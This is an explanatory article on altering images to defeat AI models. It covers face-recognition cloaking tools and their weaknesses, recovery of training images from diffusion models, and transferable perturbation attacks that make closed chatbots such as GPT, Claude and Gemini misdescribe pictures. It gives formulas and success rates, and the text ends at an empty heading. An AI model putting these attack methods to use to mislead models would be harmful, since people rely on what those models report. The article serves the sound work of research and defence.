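A face recognition service can identify a stranger by comparing a photograph of them with pictures scraped from the web. Two free tools, Fawkes (2020), from the laboratory that later made Nightshade, and LowKey (2021), slightly alter a person's photographs before they go online, so that the service stores a misleading record of the face. Both worked almost perfectly in their developers' tests on commercial services. But in 2021 other researchers showed that a collector can undo the protection by keeping the photographs, for years if necessary, and trying new models on them.

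### From a scraped photograph to a name

Clearview AI, an American company, sells face searches to police and other government agencies. Its advertising, quoted by 404 Media, lists news media, mugshot websites and public social media among its sources. The company had 3 billion images in March 2020, according to Fortune (2020). ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026) gives the latest dated figure, more than 60 billion. An undated trade directory entry, Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*, gives "70+ billion". These figures seem to come from the company itself.

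Suppose Alice posts holiday photographs under her own name and a collector copies them. Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020), in *FoggySight*, describe what usually happens next. A neural network f turns each cropped face into an embedding, typically of 128 or 512 numbers. The collector stores it with a link to the page it came from. The stored photographs form the gallery, and a new photograph of an unknown person is a probe. The software measures the distance between two photographs as

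D(x₁, x₂) = ‖ f(x₁)/‖f(x₁)‖ − f(x₂)/‖f(x₂)‖ ‖²

Dividing each embedding by its length leaves only its direction, so the distance between two embeddings ranges from 0 when they point the same way to 4 when they point in opposite directions. A search returns the gallery photographs closest to the probe, with their links. If a street camera photographs Alice, her holiday pictures should come up first, and their links lead to her profile. Gulf News' *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* describes a Clearview prototype, InquiryIQ, that would then search the web for a matched person's addresses, employers and associates.

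The photographs used to train the network usually come from a separate collection. A common one, MS-Celeb-1M, has over five million pictures of about 85,000 people. The network learns from these to tell faces apart in general, so it can recognise people who weren't in the training photographs. Adding Alice to the gallery takes one photograph and no training.

An outsider can tamper with either the training set or the gallery of photos that a service matches faces against. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) altered some people's pictures in a training set, and the resulting model recognised those people only 8% of the time. This method protects people only from a collector who trains on their pictures. If a service trained its network on celebrities, someone else who wants to avoid recognition has to change the photos in its gallery. Researchers call this poisoning too, although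 it leaves the model unchanged.

### How the tools shift a stored face

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, designed their tool for a collector who trains a model on Alice's pictures, but it can also mislead a gallery search. From a public set of faces, Fawkes picks a person T whose embeddings lie far from hers. For each of her photographs x, it takes a photograph x_T of that person and searches for a perturbation δ:

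min_δ Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)) + λ · max(|δ| − ρ, 0)

The formula has the same structure as Nightshade's, with Φ as the stand-in model and ρ as the limit on visible change.

The pictures stored under Alice's name now lie near T. An unaltered picture from a street camera still has the embedding of her real face, which is far from those pictures, so the closest match is some third person. This only works if the gallery contains a suitable third person, as a gallery of billions easily does. When the collector's model covered just two people, Fawkes succeeded 68% of the time, and with more than six it succeeded over 99% of the time.

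Perturbations made with one model shifted a photo's embedding much less in another. Shan and colleagues therefore trained their stand-in models further on perturbed pictures, until small changes no longer affected the models' output. A perturbation that works on a model trained this way tends to work on others too, and the success rate rose to at least 95% for every pair of models they tried.

They also uploaded 50 altered photographs of one of the researchers to three commercial services, then searched with 32 unaltered ones. Ordinary perturbations prevented recognition every time on Microsoft's service, 34% of the time on Amazon's, and never on Face++, a Chinese service. Perturbations made with a robust stand-in model worked every time on all three.

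Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, thought this test too easy, partly because the gallery was so small. Their own tool has no target person. It pushes each photograph's embedding as far as possible from where it started:

max_x′ (1/2n) Σ_i [ ‖f_i(A(x)) − f_i(A(x′))‖² + ‖f_i(A(x)) − f_i(A(G(x′)))‖² ] − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

x′ is the altered photograph. The sum runs over n = 4 stand-in models so that the result doesn't depend too closely on any one of them. A finds, crops and aligns the face, as a real service would. G blurs the picture, so the tool has to find changes that survive blurring. The last term limits how visible the changes are.

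Cherepanova and colleagues used FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities, and protected the photographs of 100 of those celebrities. When they tested Amazon's service, they added a million pictures of other people to the gallery. They also counted how often the right person appeared among the 50 closest matches, because police often work from a list of suspects.

| Unaltered probes recognised | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
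|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among the 50 closest | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

By this measure, Fawkes had almost no effect on a search that returned 50 candidates. The test used the first version of Fawkes. Its developers released a stronger one, version 1.0, in April 2021. The LowKey figures are impressive, but they come from tests against the services of that time.

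### A fixed photograph against a changing model

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that no tool of this kind can protect people for long. Once a collector has copied a person's photograph, that person cannot change the perturbation in the copy. Faces change slowly, so the photograph stays useful for a decade or more. The perturbation has to fool every model the collector might adopt in that time, because the collector needs only one that works.

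Better tools would not remove the collector's advantage. Once its model can recognize Alice in the altered photographs she posted in 2020, the collector can ignore any she posts later with a stronger tool. The collector can also study Fawkes and LowKey, which, like Nightshade, are public, whereas Alice cannot inspect the collector's model and never learns whether her perturbation worked.

Shan and colleagues had tested some countermeasures themselves. Blurring the pictures or adding noise barely helped the collector, but training a model to be extremely robust cut Fawkes's success rate to 64%. A stronger perturbation raised it back to 100%, but Alice could apply it only to pictures she had not yet posted.

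Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both of the collector's options on FaceScrub. In each trial, they altered all of one celebrity's gallery photographs and left those of the other 529 celebrities unchanged. They repeated this with 20 celebrities and averaged the results.

For the first option, training against the tool, researchers ran Fawkes and LowKey on pictures of 265 other celebrities. They then trained a face model, called WebFace after its training data, to give the same name to a picture before and after alteration. Before this training, the model misidentified protected people 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected people. Afterwards it did no worse on protected people than on anyone else, although this training had not included their altered pictures. The researchers also trained a detector on 25 people's photographs. On 20 new people, it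 detected 99.8% of the altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered. LightShed later used public tools in much the same way against Nightshade.

In the second option, the collector knows nothing about the tools and switches to another model. The researchers tried seven models. One was a version of CLIP that they had trained further on faces and then blended with the original to keep its resistance to small changes.

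| Tool | Released | Models it misled | Models that resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | WebFace, its own stand-in | The other six |
| LowKey | January 2021 | All six ordinary face models | Adapted CLIP |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | The five older face models | MagFace, adapted CLIP |

LowKey gave its users only limited protection against the adapted CLIP model. The model misidentified 16% of their photographs, about twice its error rate on ordinary ones, but it still recognised most of the altered photographs.

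Radiya-Dixit and colleagues present these results as evidence that protection fails over time, but the dates don't quite support that. MagFace appeared in March 2021, a month before the version of Fawkes it defeated, and OpenAI released CLIP in the same month as LowKey. The tests show that the perturbations failed against unfamiliar models, whether or not those models were newer. A separate experiment on ordinary object recognition gives better evidence about time. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among a model's top five, and altered pictures to mislead four models from 2015 or earlier, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 0%. A model from December 2015 scored only 36% on the altered pictures, but one from October 2020 scored 86%. The trend was uneven, since some models from 2019 did worse than some from 2018. The distinction matters little for Alice, because a collector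 can adopt an unfamiliar model as easily as a new one.

The adapted CLIP was slightly less accurate than MagFace on unaltered pictures, which might make a collector hesitate to use it, so the researchers combined the two. The combined system ran MagFace first and used CLIP only when MagFace found no close match, which happened for fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures. It was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and kept most of CLIP's resistance to altered pictures.

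### If the collector does not adapt

The argument assumes that the collector eventually changes its model. If it doesn't, the perturbation keeps working as well as it did at first. Even then, with the WebFace model, protected people still came up as the closest match between 23% and 45% of the time, and they would presumably appear more often in a list of 50 candidates.

A collector of face photographs has little reason to adapt its models specifically to counter tools that alter them. Fawkes had been downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021, and even if every user had altered 100 photographs, these would make up less than 0.1% of a collection of 60 billion. But companies replace their models anyway to improve accuracy, and a new model may defeat the tools by accident.

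Switching models requires the original pictures, because embeddings from different models can't be compared. A collector that had kept only the embeddings would need to download everything again, and by then Alice might have deleted her photographs. Clearview shows its customers the matching pictures, so it presumably keeps copies. Reprocessing them would not be a serious obstacle, since at an assumed 1,000 faces a second, one processor would need about 700 days for 60 billion images, and a hundred processors would need a week.

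One possible improvement is to add a secret random element for each user, so that a collector who trains on other people's altered pictures learns little about Alice's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues knew of no tool that did this, and point out that it wouldn't help if the collector changed models. Alice's altered pictures would have to withstand models that don't exist yet, and Pleimling and colleagues had little success in 2026 even when they designed face protection to withstand one known cleaning model.

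### If some photographs are unaltered

Shan and colleagues found that Fawkes's success rate fell below 39% when more than 15% of a person's photographs were unaltered. In their test, a classifier was trained on all the pictures together, so the altered ones still had some influence. A gallery search instead identifies a new photograph by the single closest picture, so the altered pictures don't offset an unaltered one that matches more closely. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unaltered photograph could greatly reduce the protection.

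Mixing photographs altered by old and new versions of a tool also weakens its protection. Fawkes 1.0 misled the model it was designed for 100% of the time, but only 6% of the time when half of a person's photographs carried the older version's perturbation instead. People who had relied on the older version could not regain their privacy by updating.

Few people can keep every unaltered picture of themselves offline. Friends post group photographs, and Clearview also takes pictures from news sites and mugshot pages, which the people shown cannot alter first. Most adults also had photographs online before Fawkes existed. A collector worried about perturbations could search only pictures from before July 2020 and would mainly miss people who were still children then or had stayed off the web. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also warn, as critics later did about Glaze, that people may trust the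 tools too much.

### Decoys and false names

Alice cannot remove an unaltered photograph from a gallery, so Shan and colleagues suggest that she open a second account under another name. She would fill it with pictures of someone else, altered so that their embeddings match that of her real face. A search for Alice may then return the second account instead. In their tests, this kept the protection success rate above 87% as long as she knew which model the collector used and fewer than 31% of the collector's photographs of her were unaltered. When the pictures were altered to work against four possible models at once, the rate stayed above 65%.

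FoggySight relies on volunteers to hide a person, Alice, from face recognition. They post altered photographs under their own names, which act as decoys because a model confuses them with Alice. If the volunteers have the model that will be used to search for her, they need two to four decoys for every unaltered photograph of her. Evtimov and colleagues also tested Microsoft's service without access to its model. They needed more decoys and stronger alterations, but under the right settings they cut the identification rate to below 10%. That service returned only the closest match. If a service lists 50 candidates, volunteers would have to supply enough decoys to push Alice off the whole list.

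Unlike a perturbation in Alice's own picture, a decoy can still help after the collector has copied her unaltered photographs, because the next scrape adds it to the gallery. The collector can respond by ignoring recent pictures or adopting a model that recognises the volunteers' real faces.

If Alice posted other people's faces under her own name, she would not be hidden. The search compares faces and only then looks up names, so her real photograph would remain the closest match. The false pictures would attach her name to strangers' faces. Someone expecting a police search could exploit this by posting their own unperturbed photographs under an innocent person's name. An investigator who relied on the top match instead of looking at several results might not notice the conflict.

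### Acting after the collector

Someone who alters their profile photograph to evade face recognition is in a weaker position than the buyer of an expired domain, who can swap a picture after the collector has checked it. A face gallery already holds its own copy or embedding of the old photograph, so replacing the photograph on the profile doesn't remove the old one from the gallery.

If Alice could alter the probe, the photograph to be identified, she could adapt to a model already in use. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues agree that such attacks favour the person being identified for this reason. Researchers have made printed glasses and hat stickers that mislead a face model when someone wears them. But Alice would have to wear the disguise whenever a camera might see her, and the designs that Shan and colleagues reviewed were conspicuous and required full access to the model to make.

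Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation instead of better perturbations. Altering photographs cannot remove data that a company has already stored, but a court or regulator can order the company to delete it. In Austria, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in October 2025, according to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI* (2025). Clearview is also contesting a fine from the UK's data protection regulator. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company argues its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business.

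## Probing closed models through public images and stand-in models

Face recognition companies keep their models private, so Fawkes and LowKey have to calculate their perturbations on stand-in models. Outsiders face the same obstacle with commercial image generators and chatbots, since they can send requests and see the results but can't inspect the network or its training pictures. Public images help them in two ways. Captions from a public list suggest prompts for getting an image generator to reproduce a training picture. And models that learn from similar pictures tend to make similar mistakes, so a perturbation that misleads an open model often misleads a closed one. Both methods work without changing anything before training.

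### Recovering training pictures

An image generator starts from random noise, so the same request normally gives a different picture each time. A memorised training picture, however, comes back almost unchanged whatever the noise. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) used this repetition to recover training pictures from Stable Diffusion.

The version they studied had learned from 160 million pictures. Generators mostly memorise pictures that occur many times in the training data, so the researchers embedded every picture with CLIP, looked for near-duplicates, and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated ones. They generated 500 pictures for each caption, 175 million in total, and measured how far apart the pictures for each caption were:

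ℓ(a, b) = √( Σ_i (a_i − b_i)² / d )

Here a_i and b_i are the colour values of the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. The researchers applied the formula separately to each of 16 tiles and kept the largest result, because comparing whole pictures also matched unrelated ones that shared a grey background. If at least ten of the 500 pictures all matched one another, the program flagged them as a probable copy.

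When the researchers checked the flagged pictures against the training data, 94 were within a distance of 0.15 of a training picture. They counted 109 near-copies by eye. The program could identify 50 of these without any false alarms. More than half of the recovered pictures were photographs of a recognisable person, and 35% carried an explicit copyright notice restricting their use.

The researchers generated about 1.9 million pictures for each training picture they recovered. Most of the recovered pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, but the researchers had chosen captions from heavily duplicated pictures, so the search is weak evidence about pictures that appear only once. They tested such pictures separately, using those whose embeddings lay furthest from their neighbours. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000, while Imagen, a model Google had not released,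 reproduced three of 500. Imagen also reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data, a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's. The researchers attribute this to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller dataset.

Several of the researchers worked at Google and could look up Imagen's captions. An outsider would have to guess them, and *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods depended on captions, access to the training set or similar help. Public lists of images can supply some of this help. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses ten pictures that Midjourney 6, a closed commercial generator, appears to have memorised, each with its original caption from one such list, LAION-5B. The list also lets an outsider compare the output with the original picture. A near-copy of an unusual photograph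 is strong evidence that the developer trained on it, but failing to produce one doesn't show that the photograph was left out, since generators reproduce few of their training pictures.

### Testing whether a picture was in the training set

Membership inference has a narrower goal, which is to find out whether a model was trained on a picture the outsider already has. Training reduces a model's error on the training pictures, so the simplest test is to add noise to the picture, measure how accurately the model estimates that noise, and conclude that the picture was used in training if the error is below some threshold. The amount of noise matters because, for any picture, the estimate is easy with very little noise and hopeless with a great deal.

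A fixed threshold treats a plain blue sky and a crowded street alike, although the sky is easier to reconstruct whether or not the model has seen it. The likelihood ratio attack corrects for this. The tester trains a set of comparison models, each on a random half of the data, and records the error on picture x for the models that saw it and for those that did not. If the model under test has error l, the tester calculates

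Λ = p(l | model saw x) / p(l | model did not see x)

and answers "yes" if Λ is greater than 1, or greater than a higher cut-off if false accusations are costly. Nasr and colleagues used 16 comparison models on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny labelled pictures. The test identified 71% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. When they allowed only 0.1% false alarms, it found 7%, which rose to 44% after they averaged the error over repeated noise samples and mirror images.

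Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high when the developer used few of the pictures being tested. Suppose a photo agency tests 10,000 pictures and the developer used 100 of them. At the rates above, the test flags 71 of the 100, but also 99 of the other 9,900, so most of the flagged pictures were not used. To measure the false-alarm rate, the agency would need similar pictures that the developer certainly did not use, and these are hard to find when the training data are secret. *GenAI Confessions* used pictures made by other image generators for this purpose, but a test could then appear to work by distinguishing real photographs from generated ones. Duplicates are another problem, because a model may have learned from another copy of the same picture.

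The likelihood ratio attack is also impractical against a large commercial model because the tester would have to train several comparable models. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues put the cost of training one at millions of dollars. Cheaper tests usually need more access than a commercial service gives. According to *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025), researchers usually assume that the tester can see the intermediate results of denoising.

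Membership inference tests are improving. Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, raised the share of training pictures found at a 1% false-alarm rate by up to three times, and a version that needs only two queries could beat older methods that need 30. But their test measures errors in the denoising step, and they ran it on research collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) concludes that such tests cannot be reliable copyright evidence on their own. It studied language models, whose developers could defeat the tests by paraphrasing the text before training. For a closed image generator, a positive result is at most a reason to investigate further.

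If the training data come from a public list, searching the list is more reliable. Ramos and colleagues did this with the CLIP embeddings that LAION published for LAION-400M, counting two pictures as near-identical if their cosine similarity was at least 0.95. In a trial on 31,783 Flickr photographs, this rule found every unaltered picture but only 16% of those the researchers had rotated, cropped, recoloured or otherwise changed. It wrongly matched at most about two pairs in ten million. At that rate, each search of LAION-400M's 407 million pictures would return about 85 false matches, so somebody has to check the results. A threshold of 0.98 gave no false matches in the trial but missed more altered copies. A match also shows only that the picture is on the list, and a developer may have filtered it out before training.

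### How a stand-in guides the change to a picture

To make a chatbot describe the Mill Street stop sign as a speed limit sign, an outsider needs a photograph of a speed limit sign and some open models. If x is the stop sign, x_t the speed limit sign, and f_1 to f_m the image encoders of m open CLIP models, the outsider looks for the perturbation

max_δ (1/m) Σ_j cos( f_j(x + δ), f_j(x_t) ), subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every colour value i

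The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A perturbation that works on only one encoder adds little to the average, so the search tends to find changes that work on all of them.

The limit ε applies to each red, green and blue value of each pixel. If a pixel on the sign has the values 180, 40 and 45 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a limit of 8/255 lets the outsider set its red value anywhere from 172 to 188, its green from 32 to 48, and its blue from 37 to 53. People would hardly notice a change of 3% of the scale, but a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to change. If changing each value by one step in the right direction raised the similarity by just 0.0000005, changing all of them by eight steps would raise it by 0.6. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift it by only about 0.0016. The effect of each change is less simple in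 a real encoder, so the program takes hundreds of small steps and recalculates the best direction each time.

Li, Zhao and colleagues added random cropping to this search in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) and called the result M-Attack. At each of 300 steps, their program cuts out a random region covering at least half of the picture, enlarges it, and moves its embedding towards that of the target picture. The perturbation then has to suggest a speed limit sign in many overlapping parts of the photograph. Without cropping, the altered picture came closer to the target on the stand-ins but misled commercial models less often, because the perturbation had adapted too closely to the stand-ins.

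### Why models share mistakes

One explanation is that the mistakes come from the data. Training pictures contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the caption, so models can learn to rely on them. If photographs of speed limit signs tend to share some texture, models of different designs may all learn to associate it with those signs, and an outsider could add it to a stop sign to make them misread it. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) credits this explanation to a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues. Other researchers point to similarities in the models' internal features or in their boundaries between categories, according to *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024). These explanations overlap, since similar data could produce both kinds of similarity.

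Experiments have only partly separated the effect of shared training data from that of shared architecture. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) compared two of OpenAI's CLIP models that differ in architecture but were probably trained on the same data. After a rotation aligned the two models' embeddings, image embeddings from one matched caption embeddings from the other better than in pairs of models trained on different data. This supports the emphasis on data, but the two architectures were similar, differing mainly in how finely they divide an image, and the comparison measured agreement between models rather than the success of attacks.

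An attack built on a stand-in model may fail against the target even when the two models share training data and architecture. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) trained 102 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and found that how well perturbations carried over depended noticeably on which classifier served as the stand-in. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that success depended most on how similar the stand-in was to the target and how smoothly the stand-in's output changed as the image changed.

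A direct test would vary the shared data while holding the architecture fixed. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) describes such a design, in which pairs of networks share varying proportions of their categories and images. It used a reduced version of ImageNet, and nobody seems to have done the same with models the size of CLIP. The effect of shared data is harder to test on commercial models, whose developers disclose neither the data nor the encoder. Many vision-language models contain a ready-made encoder such as CLIP. If a closed model does too, the outsider may be attacking a model closely related to the stand-in, and shared training data would explain only part of the attack's success.

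### Results on commercial models

Li and colleagues prepared 100 pictures with three open CLIP models and asked commercial models to describe them. Each model also described the target picture, and GPT-4o scored how similar the two descriptions were. A score above 0.3 out of 1 counted as a success.

| Pixel limit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
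| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

The best earlier method had reached 42%, 48% and 23% at the largest limit. But most of M-Attack's successes were approximate. The researchers had labelled each target with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and even at 16/255, GPT-4o's descriptions contained all of them only 13% of the time and Claude's only 3%.

Newer models are still vulnerable. In August 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues tested an attack on 1,000 pairs of pictures at 16/255, counting a similarity score of at least 0.5 as a success (*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*). The attack succeeded 81.2% of the time on Gemini 3.7 Flash, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, and between 55.7% and 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6. It matches small regions of the picture as well as the whole, and varies brightness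 and colour balance during the search so that the perturbation does not depend on exact pixel values. In a smaller test on six slightly older models, leaving out the brightness and colour changes cut the average success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%.

Much of the progress has come from using the same stand-in models better. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used the same three CLIP models as M-Attack but averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models, compared with M-Attack's 36.2%. They compared, layer by layer, how CLIP and two open vision-language models arrange the same 1,000 captioned pictures, and found that agreement was not always greatest at the last layer. Earlier attacks had used only the last layer, so the team designed its attack to match several late layers at once. They also report that longer reasoning by the target model did not reliably protect it,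 which makes sense if the model reasons in words about a picture its encoder has already misread.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as success. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports 97% success on GPT-5 with a score threshold of 0.3, but 69% with 0.5 and 28% with 0.8. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) requires a score of 0.9 and reports success rates of only 3% to 15% on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The altered picture often makes a model name the wrong subject, but seldom makes it describe the target in full. Naming the wrong subject would be enough for someone who wants a stop sign read as a speed limit sign. Human judgments also give the lenient threshold some support. Three people judged 300 of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results without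 seeing the scores and counted 77.7% as successes, compared with 79.3% for the automatic method.

Different teams also get very different results from the same attack. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that M-Attack succeeded 9% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Jia and colleagues found a 42.5% success rate even with a stricter threshold. Jia and colleagues used five stand-in models instead of the original three, which may explain part of the gap. The exact percentages are less certain than the general finding that closed models often misread these pictures.

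The tests also used small pictures, 224 pixels on each side, and mostly the larger limit of 16/255, which makes the changes more likely to show on plain backgrounds. However, someone who sends a picture to a finished model can prepare a new picture whenever the model changes, an advantage that Fawkes users lack.

### Removing duplicates

Developers can make it harder to recover training pictures from a model by removing duplicates from its training data. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites an estimate that almost a third of the two billion pictures used to train the first version of Stable Diffusion were near-duplicates. Many dataset builders remove pictures that share both a web address and a caption, but this misses most near-duplicates.

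Nasr and colleagues tested a stricter method on CIFAR-10. They removed 5,275 near-duplicates from 50,000 pictures, trained a new generator, and produced about a million pictures with it. The new generator reproduced 986 training pictures, 23% fewer than the original's 1,280. The researchers expect a larger effect on web-scale models, where copying depended more strongly on duplication, but they did not test this. Imagen reproduced three pictures that appeared only once in its training data, so removing duplicates would not stop all copying. The researchers also tried differentially private training, which limits how much any one picture can influence the model, but training failed every time.

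Removing duplicates does nothing against perturbed pictures, which exploit patterns spread across the whole collection.

### Hardening the encoder

An ordinary CLIP model has almost no resistance to an attacker who can inspect it. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that direct attacks cut its accuracy to 3% or less on eight of nine image datasets and to 14.7% on the ninth. Without an attack, its accuracy ranged from 20.1% to 87.4%.

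Developers can train the encoder on perturbed pictures so that small changes affect its output less. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), this training takes large amounts of data and computing power, and the gains often do not carry over fully to a vision-language model built around the encoder. A model hardened this way can also help attackers if its developer publishes it. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested perturbations made on many different models for 2,000 ImageNet pictures and found that those made on hardened models misled other models more effectively. The makers of Fawkes had used the same effect by hardening their own stand-ins.

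Unusual encoders offer some protection, at least for a while. In 2025 Claude was much harder to mislead than GPT-4o, perhaps because its encoder was less similar to CLIP. Attackers responded by using more varied stand-ins. Jia and colleagues added DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions, and the encoder of an open vision-language model. With these stand-ins, Claude Opus 4.8 was the easiest to mislead of the six commercial models in their main test, at 82.2%. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) also reports that perturbations transfer better as the number of stand-ins grows. A developer could run several different encoders and reject pictures when their results conflict, but attackers already search for changes that work on many encoders at once.

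### Cleaning pictures before the model reads them

Preprocessing takes less work because the developer doesn't change the model, but slightly alters each incoming picture to try to destroy the perturbation. Jia and colleagues tested six treatments against their own attack and M-Attack-v2, an improved version of M-Attack. The table gives average success rates on six commercial models, with 100 pairs of pictures for each.

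| Treatment | Jia and colleagues' attack | M-Attack-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 63.8% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 80.3% | 55.7% |
| Fewer colour levels (4 bits) | 77.8% | 50.8% |
| Smoothing by total variation | 73.7% | 49.5% |
| ComDefend, a compression network | 61.8% | 37.0% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 60.5% | 34.3% |
| DISCO, a network that rebuilds the picture | 58.7% | 29.7% |

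JPEG compression, which many websites apply anyway, makes little difference. The best treatment cuts the newer attack's success rate by less than a third, to about the level that M-Attack-v2 reached with no defence. The median filter does nearly as well as DISCO and takes almost no compute, but it blurs small print because it replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, DiffPure, the diffusion-based cleaner, reduced another attack's average success rate from 43.25% to 25.83%. This fall of about 40% is larger than any treatment in the table achieved against the newer attack, but smaller than the median filter achieved against M-Attack-v2. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) notes that this kind of cleaning often takes a lot of computing power, and a chatbot provider would have to run it on every picture users send. Attackers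 can also adapt to preprocessing, as Wu and colleagues did in their attack on captioning models.

### Limiting queries

Limiting requests works well against attempts to recover training pictures. The search of Imagen took 500,000 generated pictures to find 23 copies. At 1,000 pictures a day, the same search would take one account 500 days, although an outsider could divide the work among many accounts. Request limits can't protect a model that anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion.

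Query limits do very little against perturbed pictures, because the outsider does nearly all the work on stand-in models. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured how much access to the target helps. Their method covers parts of a picture with grey squares, asks a model about each version, and concentrates the perturbation on the regions that most affect the answers. This takes 121 queries per picture, three about each of 40 covered versions and one about the original. When they sent the queries to the target, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they sent them to an open model instead, without querying the target beforehand, the rates were 93%, 81% and 64%. With 100 pictures per model, differences of four to six points could be due to chance.

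## Photographs used to monitor nuclear facilities

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. These checks, called safeguards, include visits, cameras and seals on containers, and analysts search the web for signs of undeclared activity. An image classifier could help them pick out the few useful photographs. But public photographs of nuclear equipment are rare, and many come from the governments and companies under inspection. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US government, have shown that a barely visible change to a photograph can make a classifier overlook a cooling tower. Such classifiers still seem to be at the research stage.

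### What a classifier would do for inspectors

Routine inspections cover the facilities that a country declares. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) traces the interest in open-source intelligence to cases that those inspections missed, including Iran's covert work and the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. According to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), the IAEA now considers three kinds of information: what the country reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as scientific papers, trade records, news and social media. A program called OSIS continuously scrapes the web for this last kind. Analysts review and label what it finds, and subject experts validate it before the IAEA combines it with other evidence.

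A photograph of a factory yard in a trade magazine might show a type of steel cylinder made for uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. An analyst would want to see that photograph if the country had declared no enrichment plant. A classifier could search millions of photographs for such cylinders and pass on the likely ones. It could also look for cooling towers, since the vapour rising from a tower gives a clue to how much the facility is operating.

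Some uses of AI are already routine. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), the report of an expert workshop, says that AI helps analysts prioritise open-source information and review surveillance footage, but cannot replace them or recommend conclusions. The workshop listed image search with general-purpose models only as something to explore. In January 2026 the agency announced SGAi, an initiative to find and deploy further uses of AI (IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026)).

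The use of machine learning to monitor nuclear facilities is most advanced in video review. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool that European Union inspectors are now introducing, which cut the number of events they had to review over six months from 700 to 11. The footage comes from surveillance cameras inside the installations, so nobody can add images to it by posting them online.

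### An outsider who controls the site

A state or company that runs a nuclear facility controls the site being photographed, unlike the buyer of an expired domain, who controls a web address, or an artist, who controls a picture. The operator decides who may photograph the site, publishes many of the photographs itself, and writes their captions. It knows that the IAEA collects public material, but not which pictures the agency keeps or what software it uses to examine them.

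An outsider could post altered photographs over several years so that a future classifier learns to ignore a certain container, or perturb a single revealing photograph so that an already trained classifier misses the container. The outsider could also repaint the container, put a roof over it, or publish no photographs at all. People hid things in photographs long before machine learning. Parada and colleagues mention a Swedish state agency that covered a government headquarters in aerial photographs with images of trees and fields.

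Missing or edited photographs are weak evidence of wrongdoing, because operators have honest reasons to limit what their photographs reveal. *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data* (Eggers and Sample, 2020) cites a US government alert about Russian hackers who apparently downloaded a small photograph from a company's website. When enlarged, the photograph showed the models and status of the company's control equipment.

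Like Clearview, the IAEA keeps a library of what it collects, so an operator cannot alter a photograph that the agency has already saved.

### The cooling-tower demonstration

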